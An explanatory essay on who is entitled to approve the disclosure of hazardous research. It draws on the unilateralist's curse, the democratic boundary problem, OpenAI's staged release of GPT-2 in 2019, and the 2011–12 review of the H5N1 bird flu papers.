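# Who Should Have a Say Before Risky AI Research Is Disclosed

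## Why the charge of acting unilaterally depends on who should have been asked

Researchers sometimes produce a finding that could do harm if it spread, such as a way to make a virus more contagious, a weakness in a widely used cipher, or an AI model that can break into computers. Disclosing it means making it known or available to anyone outside the group that produced it, whether the whole world or a few chosen recipients. Critics call a disclosure unilateral when the discloser lacked the approval of the people entitled to give or refuse it. Those people are the decision's constituency, and critics and disclosers often have different constituencies in mind. A scientist who has the consent of every co-author but nobody else has acted unilaterally only if people outside the team were also entitled to a say.

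*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an imaginary group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publication could help people building defences, but it could also give somebody a devastating weapon. Most of the group thinks publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. He wants the same outcome as his colleagues and isn't greedy or careless, but he has come to a different estimate of how to achieve it.

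One can raise two objections to his conduct. He let the most optimistic estimate in the group settle the matter, which is a poor way to use several people's judgment. He also made a decision that was not his alone to make. The paper answers the first objection with probability theory, but the second is much harder to answer.

### A model of well-meaning people acting alone

Suppose N agents can each take some step without anyone's help, and the step has a true value V* for the common good, which may be positive or negative. Nobody knows V*. Each agent's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. The errors have cumulative distribution function F, so F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Each agent acts if and only if their own estimate is above zero.

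When V* is negative, nobody ought to act. An agent acts wrongly if their error is larger than −V*, which happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V*)^N. If one agent releases the details of the virus, the other four can't undo the release by staying silent.

If errors of judgment are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V* = −1, then the harm is as large as a typical error and F(1) is about 0.841. This gives the following results.

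| Agents able to act | At least one goes ahead | A majority is in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 78.9% | 0.7% |

According to the paper, the risk passes 50% at four agents, but the formula gives 49.9% for four, so it takes five. With twenty agents, the risk is 97%. Another of the paper's examples involves twenty countries, any one of which could cool the planet by spraying aerosols.

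Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a good's value tends to win it and overpay. In the model, the group leans towards action even though no individual does, because the highest estimate decides and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues describe the effect as the reverse side of Condorcet's jury theorem, the result that a large group of independent and moderately competent judges will tend to get the right answer by majority vote.

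The table shows only harmful steps. When a finding is beneficial (V* = +1), five agents acting on their own would fail to release it about once in ten thousand times, while a majority vote would suppress it 3.1% of the time. That is still a small risk on these numbers, but if all five must agree, at least one of them wrongly objects 57.8% of the time. The paper treats this case as the same curse with the sign reversed, and cites the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Withholding all risky research until everybody concerned has agreed would invite the same error.

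Much also depends on whether the scientists' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same mistaken risk assessment, they are in effect one agent, so the chance of a wrong release drops to 16% and a vote is no more reliable than any one scientist's judgment.

Another objection is that the curse in its full form requires people who naively act on their own first estimate, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out (the paper itself grants this). A shrewder agent would reason that their choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others must all have received discouraging evidence, which the agent's one encouraging hint can't outweigh, so the agent stays silent. But the others can reason the same way. If they do, their silence carries no information, and the agent's own hint is worth acting on after all. An agent can escape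 this loop by publishing with some probability.

The post gives an example with fifteen agents, each of whom has a private hint that is right 75% of the time, where wrongly publishing and wrongly staying silent are equally bad. Naive agents would release a harmful paper 99% of the time. Rational agents with an encouraging hint each publish about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, the chance of a harmful release is then roughly 43%, and the chance that a good paper never appears is 18%. A majority vote among the same fifteen is wrong less than 2% of the time. Rational agents acting alone are therefore less likely to release a harmful paper than naive ones, but they still do far worse than if they had talked and voted.

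Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often contain the problem. For example, a researcher whose software identifies a promising malaria drug, along with possible side effects, should almost certainly share the finding, because the later stages of drug testing exist to catch such effects. He expects the curse to be a problem where society has no such stages in place, as with unlikely catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. The airborne virus is one of these cases, because a published recipe does not go through trials before somebody can use it.

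### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as the remedy. People who act for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act or block something alone, by the amount expected in advance to remove the bias. The principle doesn't forbid acting alone. It leaves open how to comply, and the paper offers three models for doing so.

In collective deliberation, the agents share their data and reasons in the hope of reaching agreement, but people often still disagree after hearing everything relevant. Deliberation also takes time, and the agents may not know who the others are. When the contested step is itself a disclosure, sharing the information in order to discuss it may amount to the disclosure being debated.

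In the second model, agents correct their own estimates, much as an experienced bidder offers less than they think the lot is worth. Each agent supposes that their estimate is the most favourable and works out what the step would be worth if so. In the paper's worked case, the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agents' errors have the same standard deviation. Each agent should then act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. The agents don't need to communicate, but each has to know or guess how many others there are. The authors also doubt that ordinary people can do the calculations for real decisions, where value is seldom a single number.

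The third model is moral deference, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Agents keep their own opinion and give up acting on it. Almost any rule that names one decider will do the statistical work. If only the tallest scientist may choose, the chance of a wrong release among the five falls from 58% to 16%, because one error now counts instead of the largest of five. Nobody would accept that rule, of course, and it offers no protection against a tall scientist with poor judgment. The paper puts forward three more serious norms:

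1. Defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if universal deference to them would lift the curse.
2. Promote a majority vote among those capable of taking the step, abide by the result, and encourage others to do the same.
3. Where no vote is possible, act only if you judge that a majority of those capable of acting would be in favour.

An advantage of the first norm is that its institutions already exist and have some support. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for dangerous content. The norm works badly across borders, because each country can defer to its own laws, and the most permissive country then decides for all of them. The third norm depends on guessing other people's views, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. It still helps if the optimists realise that they are optimists.

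The scientist at the conference did wrong under either voting norm, because he knew that most of his colleagues objected. But if most of the laboratory had voted to publish, the same norms would have allowed it to publish its discovery of an airborne HIV without consulting anyone outside.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which three agents could take some step and two of them favour it, but millions of other people would be affected and almost all of them think it harmful. They write that it might seem morally better to hold the vote among the millions, or perhaps among everyone competent to evaluate the step. They add that a vote among only those able to act may be skewed from the start, since some people never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. There are also reasons to exclude some of those who can act. If four countries agree to abide by a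 vote on geoengineering and a fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to count the fifth country's vote. Of these arguments, Bostrom and colleagues write, "We cannot assess these arguments here." They do remark that the people capable of acting are often fairly easy to identify, which is true, but this is only a practical reason to limit the vote to them.

The model can't determine who should have been asked. Five outsiders with the same accuracy as the five scientists, and equally independent errors, would produce the same 3.1%. The model gives grounds for preferring one electorate over another only if their accuracy or independence differs, and it can't represent the idea that some people are owed a vote. It also assumes a single true value, V*, that everyone is trying to estimate. If people disagree about what counts as good, a vote is more than a noisy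 estimate of V*. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, raise both points against a similar use of the jury theorem in the debate over who should choose the values that AI systems follow. They argue that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, and that supporters of rule by experts can use it equally well by letting only experts vote.

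In one of the paper's historical cases, each side could accuse the other of acting unilaterally. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it. If the governments should have been asked, this was about as unilateral as a disclosure can be. But the staff objected that nuclear secrecy let a security elite make policy without public scrutiny, so in their view the governments had acted without asking the public.

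### The boundary problem

Political theorists recognized this difficulty long before anyone applied it to research. Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, but it doesn't determine who belongs to the group. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question, and Frederick Whelan named it the "boundary problem" in a 1983 article. Arrhenius illustrates it with Northern Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. A unionist might want voters in the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone, to decide on a settlement. An Irish nationalist would call either boundary arbitrary. Both can be sincere democrats, but a vote can't settle their dispute because they disagree about who should be included in it.

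A vote can't settle who gets to vote, because it needs an electorate of its own, which would have to be chosen by another vote, and so on without end. Whelan raised this problem against the principle that the people affected by a decision should make it. Someone would first have to decide who is affected, presumably through a vote of those affected. He concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about boundaries, and Dahl reached much the same view. The scientists with their virus would face this problem at the first vote. If only the laboratory votes on whether to include outsiders, it has already assumed that the decision belongs to the laboratory, and if outsiders vote too, they have already been included.

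Arrhenius thinks this begs the question by assuming that a vote must determine who is affected. He thinks evidence and argument should establish that, just as a utilitarian, who wants to maximise well-being, works out what well-being is without consulting the principle of utility. He separates democracy as an ideal for judging arrangements from democracy as a practical method of deciding, and holds that the ideal can determine who belongs even when no procedure can. This seems right, and it removes the logical impossibility, but it helps less with the practical dispute. Someone still has to declare the evidence sufficient and draw up the list, and the people left off it may ask who appointed that person.

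Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that theorists have made the problem harder by asking only about membership. He distinguishes domain (where and to whom a decision applies), constituency (who may take part in making it) and scope (which issues the body may decide). Dahl used "domain" for the people who make up the unit, so older texts need some care. As an example of limited scope, Oxford City Council may decide about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services, and few would call that undemocratic. Ideally, a group decides about things that are properly its business, for an area that it alone inhabits. When a case falls short of this ideal, one can adjust the domain, the constituency or the scope.

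The imagined laboratory's constituency is far too small for its domain, since a handful of scientists decide whether to publish a recipe for airborne HIV, which would affect everyone. One repair is to enlarge the constituency. Another is to shrink the domain, for instance by giving the result only to a few vaccine developers. This reduces both the benefits and the risks and, if the secret holds, the number of people with a claim to be asked. A third is to change the scope, so that the laboratory decides about its experiments and another body decides about publication. But by the time anyone argues over publication, the virus already exists, and a say over whether to make it might have been worth more.

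Miller also cautions that we need to know how a decision-making body will work before concluding that membership will protect anyone. A minority that joins a vote may lose it, and the majority may even become more hostile to the newcomers. He puts much weight on bodies that make many decisions over time, because people who lose one vote can expect to win others. People who lose a vote on a disclosure that cannot be undone have no such consolation.

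There are several rival principles for deciding who should have a say. One, which the voting norms above follow, gives it to capable agents, meaning those who could make the disclosure themselves without others' agreement. The expert-constituency view gives it to those competent to judge the risks and benefits. The all-affected principle gives it to everyone whose interests the decision affects. Fung and Gray introduce this principle with a fictional Texan whose private geoengineering project would affect everyone in the world, so everyone should have a say in it. The all-subjected principle limits the say to those bound by the authority that makes the decision. In the virus case, the first principle gives a say to a few laboratories, the second to a somewhat larger circle of virologists and security specialists, and the third to all of humanity. The fourth gives it to nobody obvious, because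 a scientist who talks at a conference binds no one, but it becomes relevant once a government claims the power to permit or forbid the talk. Other candidates include review committees, company staff and panels of lay citizens. Each is a definite group, but anyone who proposes one still has to explain why its approval should count for people outside it.

There may be no single correct principle. Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* that who should decide depends on the practice and the values it serves. When a university department hires a lecturer, for example, the whole department might vote or a committee might choose, perhaps with outside experts, and the best method depends on local circumstances. On this view, the people who should have a say over a bird flu paper may well differ from those who should have a say over an AI model.

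### Being told, being consulted and having to approve

"They never asked us" can express at least three complaints: that people were not informed, that they were not consulted, or that their approval was not sought. Informing people means telling them what one has decided or is about to decide. Consulting them means asking for their views while remaining free to act against those views. Needing their approval means having no right to proceed until they say yes. Only people whose approval is needed are part of the constituency in the strict sense. A developer who has briefed a government, or gathered comments from a hundred outside specialists, may still have acted unilaterally relative to all of them.

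A stronger role in a decision needs a stronger justification. According to Miller, people whose interests are at stake can in general demand that the deciding body give those interests due consideration. In some cases they should also have a chance to put their views to the body directly, and in fewer cases they should be members of it. Job candidates have a great deal at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Valentini instead distinguishes who decides from how they decide, and places consultation under the second. Arrhenius uses "influence" more broadly, so that it can mean a vote, a veto or merely a right to join the discussion. A defender of the all-affected principle who means only the right to join the discussion is asking for much less than the slogan suggests, and can agree with many of the principle's critics.

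Organisations have an interest in blurring the difference between consulting people and getting their consent. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an OpenAI grant programme for making participation "purely advisory" while the company kept the power to govern. Such consultation can be worth having, but it is not consent. People who were entitled only to a hearing make the opposite mistake when they speak as though they had held a veto.

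Some theorists focus instead on what happens after the decision. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* considers how outsiders who are affected by an AI company's products, or depend on them, could challenge its choices about development and use. When the company can withdraw or alter a product, a right to challenge its decisions may give outsiders much of the protection that a right to approve them would. It gives far less protection once a method has been published, because a successful challenge cannot undo the publication.

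Secrecy makes consultation harder, because researchers cannot consult people about a finding without telling them something about it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) discuss this problem in an endnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the 2016 article. If a few HIV experts know how to make the virus airborne, outsiders lack the fact that matters most in judging whether to release that knowledge, and telling them would release it. For a hypothetical vote, *The Unilateralist's Curse* suggests that the experts imagine a world in which everyone knows the secret and ask whether a majority there would want it released in the actual world, where few know it. This takes the outsiders' interests into account without revealing anything, but the experts still vote on the outsiders' behalf. The scientist at the conference could have done this exercise sincerely and concluded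 that a majority would want publication.

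## GPT-2 in 2019: a vote among those able to publish

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It published a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening line, it could write several coherent paragraphs, though it usually took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company, including fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam.

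OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) gives the company's account of the process.

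| 2019 | Size released | Outsiders involved |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | People who commented on a draft of the announcement |
| May | 355 million | Partners in AI and security, who received the larger models |
| August | 774 million | Four research partners, and more than five groups that had built their own copies |
| November | 1.5 billion | The same four partners, whose results bore on the decision |

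Eleven people commented on the February draft, including OpenAI staff such as its co-founder Greg Brockman and outsiders such as the law professors Rebecca Crootof and Ryan Calo. Staff later talked with policymakers, companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and activists who worked on online abuse. None of them had a vote. The research partners came closest, since OpenAI said that their findings could change its plan for the final release. But OpenAI had picked the partners and negotiated the terms of their access to the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly because testers may otherwise fear losing it if they report something unflattering.

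### Two copies outside the company

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model on computers that Google lent free to researchers. He worked on it for about 200 hours and spent 600 to 800 euros on other computing. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his explanations at length. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July, gave his reasons in 11,000 words and asked anyone who disagreed to try to change his mind. Many who responded, "maybe even a majority", supported him.

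Leahy talked with three OpenAI researchers for an hour and remained unconvinced. He changed his plan after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Leahy came to think that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers should be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2.

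His copy turned out not to work very well. In *Addendum*, Leahy compared the two models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, roughly equivalent to a choice among nine equally likely words, while his model's was 109. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. He held it back anyway, because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because releasing it would undermine his message. One commenter on LessWrong called this purely symbolic and suspected that attention from prestigious people had swayed him. Another thought he should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum, although Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy hadn't gone public.

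Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice soon after the August release. They had no experience of language modelling and used about $50,000 of computing, which Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argue that if two novices could copy the model, many others could too, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. They had repeatedly tried and failed to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions.

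### The objections and the evidence of misuse

From the start, many machine-learning researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Others defended the decision, including The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which replied to an open letter asking for the model.

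Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, trace such disputes to three kinds of belief. People disagree about the risks, including the risk that secrecy concentrates power in a few wealthy labs. They disagree about whether restricting a release achieves anything if others will soon publish, and about whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon, in which case it makes sense to practise on harmless ones. Leahy changed his plan for this last reason. Whittlestone and Ovadya also list questions that the field still had to answer, including who should be involved in publication decisions.

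Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI took the term "responsible disclosure" from the practice of warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan objected that the delay in such cases is often only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he called them dangerous and said this was a reason for openness, since defenders needed access to them. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that publicity helps in computer security because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but no one can do the same for credulous readers. When Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University showed people articles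 by GPT-2, many readers noticed inaccuracies but explained them away.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that publishing does no harm if somebody else is about to publish. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The Brown students clearly relied on the argument that Shevlane and Dafoe reject, and OpenAI counted likely replication among its reasons for the May release.

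OpenAI's staff looked for misuse on public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is only partly reassuring, because the staff could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing, and for most of the year the public had only the smaller versions.

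Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could produce consistent propaganda after further training on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist or anarchist texts. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, although OpenAI had said in August that a usable system would probably need at least 99.9%. In the Cornell survey, people rated the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But the same reasoning could be used at every stage of a staged release, since each version can look harmless compared with the one before.

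GPT-2 is no longer a major worry. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that by 2024 one could train a model of its class for about $20, and much larger ones were openly available. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI in 2019, has since applied a lesson from traders to the episode, that one can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. That seems fair, since convincing machine-written text did become cheap, though not with GPT-2. Staged release is still used, but people disagree about it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion tried it in 2022, and somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first stage.

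### Who would have had a ballot

Suppose the builders of these models had adopted the norm that Bostrom and colleagues propose and held a majority vote among everyone able to release something like GPT-2. This electorate is attractive because its members are usually easy to identify. A lab either has such a model or doesn't, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whom the model affects or who counts as an expert.

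Even so, drawing up the list would have been hard. OpenAI was unsure whom to approach in other organisations, and the conversations required people to talk candidly about proprietary systems. Nobody making a list in February would have thought of Gokaslan and Cohen. A list made in June would have included Leahy by mistake, because he announced his copy before he had tested it properly.

Solaiman and colleagues name seven builders of models like GPT-2. Five withheld or delayed their largest versions: OpenAI, Leahy, Hugging Face, AI21, and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The Brown students and Salesforce published theirs. If the builders' actions reflect how they would have voted, they opposed immediate release five to two. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, one release was enough to override the majority.

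A vote among capable agents looks much worse when people acquire the capability because they favour the project. Suppose 100 labs assess a project whose true value is V* = −1, with the same normally distributed errors as before. Each lab has a 15.9% chance of judging it worthwhile, so about 16 do. Those 16 develop the ability to carry it out, and the other 84 spend their money on something else. A vote among the capable labs is then unanimous for release, while a vote among all 100 goes 84 to 16 against. The 16 labs' average estimate is about +0.5, so even pooling their opinions would not reveal the mistake. The vote has no effect, because the optimists would have done the same without it.

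The example assumes that the 16 labs learn nothing while they build. Suppose instead that each lab makes a second, independent assessment before voting, as accurate as the first, and votes on the average of the two. The motion would then fail by roughly 11 to 5. Testing a system after building it can therefore undo much of the bias, if the builders give the new evidence as much weight as their first assessment.

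Selection would have skewed a vote on GPT-2 less, because language models have many uses and a company may build one for its own products without wanting to release it. But anyone who thought the model should stay private had no reason to spend $50,000 copying it, and both Leahy and the Brown students made their copies intending to publish them. Supporters of release could also have gained votes by training more models.

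The bias can also run against disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the others who could have leaked the study held high-level security clearances and presumably would have voted against leaking it. Governments give clearances to people they expect to keep secrets, so a vote among them would be as skewed as one among the 16 labs. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider group might have backed Ellsberg.

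Correcting the bias would require giving votes to labs that could have built the model and chose not to, or to people competent to judge it who would never have built it, like the members of the expert panels on bird flu. Either step gives up the main advantage of the original electorate, which is that its members can be identified from the record of who trained a large language model. There is seldom a record of who considered training one and decided against it.

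### Voters who would publish anyway

A vote doesn't restrain anybody who plans to ignore it. Counting such a person's vote is unfair to the other voters, who give up some of their freedom to act. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding those who plan to ignore the vote may also encourage people to give up that freedom.

There is a good argument for excluding any lab that would ignore a vote against publication. Losing the vote restrains labs that want to publish but requires little of those opposed, since one willing lab is enough to disclose the research. If such a lab wants to publish, it can do so without winning the vote, although winning would make its conduct look more respectable. Its vote can change what happens only if it opposes publication, and it would then be restraining others by a rule that it would not have obeyed itself.

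A lab that won't agree to be bound by a vote may still have an estimate as accurate as anyone else's. Excluding it would not stop it from publishing and might make it harder to persuade. Leahy promised only to listen, not to obey a majority, and that was enough for others to persuade him. A rule that admitted only those who had bound themselves in advance would have excluded him and OpenAI, which consulted many people but kept the decision for itself. It seems better to hear everyone's evidence and give votes only to those who agree beforehand to accept the result.

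### Whether careful agents need a vote

Perhaps capable agents could do without a vote if they reasoned well enough. In the model from *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, agents who take account of one another's silence publish only some of the time. As their number grows, the chance of a harmful release does not climb towards certainty. It settles at

1 − [q(1 − p) / ((1 − q)p)]^((1 − p)/(2p − 1))

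where p is the chance that an agent's private hint is right, and q is how confident an agent must be that publication is good before wanting it. With p at 75% and q at 50%, the limit is 42%, about the same as the figure for fifteen agents. If the agents demand 70% confidence instead, the limit falls to 12%, but a good paper then goes unpublished 69% of the time.

The agents must also trust one another to reason in the same way. As evidence that people can do this, the post cites research on federal auctions, where firms bid with impressive rationality. Firms that bid often can learn from overpaying, but a student who has just trained their first language model has had no such practice.

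In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people behave in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played economic games. Everyone who could impose an outcome on the group had the same goal but different information.

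In *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of the games, a prize is in box A or box B with equal probability. Each player privately receives a hint that points to one box and has a stated reliability between 51% and 100%. The group must open B if any player insists on it, and otherwise opens A.

Somebody playing alone should open B on any hint that favours it. In a group, the player should also allow for the others' silence, which is evidence for A. If n players all wait for a hint of reliability t or more, and every reliability is equally common, the best t satisfies

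t/(1 − t) = ((2 − t)/t)^(n − 1)

This gives 67% for two players, 82% for five and 93% for twenty. When the prize is in A, five players who act on any hint for B will wrongly open B 76% of the time. If they wait for 82%, this falls to 16%, but they will also miss a prize in B 13% of the time. Opening whichever box most of the hints favour gives an error rate of about 10%, whether the prize is in A or B. Rational players therefore come close to matching a vote in this game because they can wait for strong evidence, which agents whose hints are all equally reliable cannot do.

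Lewis and colleagues found that participants often imposed an outcome when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But participants also disliked being solely responsible for a bad surprise, and sometimes held back from a step that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so participants acted alone too often. Their dislike of sole responsibility made them do so less often when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

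OpenAI was in roughly that position in February 2019. By late summer, the Brown students believed that an "overwhelming number" of people could copy the model, and they had little reason to feel that the outcome depended on them. A vote would have been more useful then than in February, but finding all the voters would have been much harder.

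## The bird flu papers of 2011–12: two expert panels and two answers

If only those able to publish can vote, people who never wanted the capability are left out. On the expert-constituency view, the say should go to people competent to judge the risks and benefits, whether or not they could make the disclosure themselves. The US government and the World Health Organization (WHO) came close to this view in the winter of 2011–12, when each asked a group of experts about the same bird flu research. The two groups gave opposite advice, and one of them then reversed its position.

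H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By February 2012 the WHO had counted 584 human cases and 345 deaths, according to AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012), and Indonesia was the worst-affected country. The virus did not spread easily between people, and nobody knew whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Both had funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Publication could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but could also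 help someone make one.

### Redaction, then publication

The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside specialists in biology, medicine, public health, security and law. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that eight members received the manuscripts by courier on 12 October 2011, with orders to destroy them after reading. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, which took hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board, created in 2005, had never before asked for such a restriction.

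Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the acting chair, told a Senate committee that the members unanimously opposed full publication but disagreed about whether to recommend redaction instead (*Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, 2012). The members explained their reasons in a statement in *Science* on 31 January 2012, which also appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged that full publication would do more harm than good. They also wrote that the choice facing the life sciences should not be "relegated to small segments of government, the scientific community, or society", and compared the moment to the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

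*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication. The journals held the papers back anyway, and on 20 January Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers suspended such experiments for 60 days.

The WHO then invited 22 people to Geneva for 16 and 17 February. According to CIDRAP News' *FLU NEWS SCAN* (2012), they included both researchers, editors from both journals, Keim, Anthony Fauci of the NIH, representatives of WHO influenza centres, health officials from Indonesia, Vietnam and China, and one specialist in ethics and law. The head of Fouchier's own institute also attended. The group agreed that full disclosure was preferable "from a public health perspective" and that redaction would not work, because knowledgeable scientists could fill in the missing details and nobody had a way to give them to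 the right people around the world while keeping them secret. The group wanted a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of its safety and security before publication.

The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. The table includes the votes from NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

| Date | Group | Kawaoka's paper | Fouchier's paper |
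|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2011 | US board | Redact | Redact |
| 16–17 February 2012 | WHO meeting, 22 invited | Publish in full, by consensus | Publish in full, by consensus |
| 29–30 March 2012 | US board, 18 members voting | Publish in full, unanimously | Publish after clarifications, 12 to 6 |

On 20 April the NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the US health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, and Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* that he was prepared to publish without one. A Dutch ambassador chaired another expert meeting on 23 April. Its programme, *International Expert Meeting H5N1* (2012), lists talks by Fouchier, Kawaoka and a WHO official who summarised the Geneva discussions. The Dutch government granted the licence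 a few days later, and *Science* published the paper in June. If Fouchier had published without the licence, he would have acted unilaterally towards his own government, but with the support of the American board and the Geneva meeting.

### Why the answers differed

A change of membership cannot explain why the board changed its mind. In March, its members voted 12 to 6 in favor of Fouchier's paper. If another four had attended and all voted against it, the paper would still have passed by 12 to 10.

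Some of the change came from new facts. In Geneva the researchers explained that their viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets, which some people had not realised. The board also saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, which made the findings look more useful for surveillance. Keim testified that, after a classified briefing, many members had the impression that full publication would not appreciably raise the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences.

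The board's options had changed too. Collins told the members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system for selective sharing quickly. They now had to choose between full publication and none. Anyone who ranked redaction first, full publication second and suppression last would have rejected full publication in November and voted for it in March, even if their estimates of the risks and benefits had not changed. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access, so the loss of that option may well account for some of the twelve votes.

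The board also described its standard differently on the two occasions. In January the members said they had weighed harms against benefits. In March they said they favoured unrestricted communication unless misuse posed a significant near-term risk, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. A paper whose expected harm slightly exceeded its expected benefit would fail the January test but might pass the March one, and data about ferrets can't show which test is right.

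The new information may be enough to explain the vote on Kawaoka's paper. His virus was a hybrid of low virulence, and once the members understood this, nobody voted against publication. They disagreed about Fouchier's paper, though they had all read the same manuscript and heard the same presentation. The majority thought his viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the viruses appeared to be as pathogenic as the strain he had started with, and that the paper would soon enable somebody to misuse the work. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said nothing he heard had reassured him on either point.

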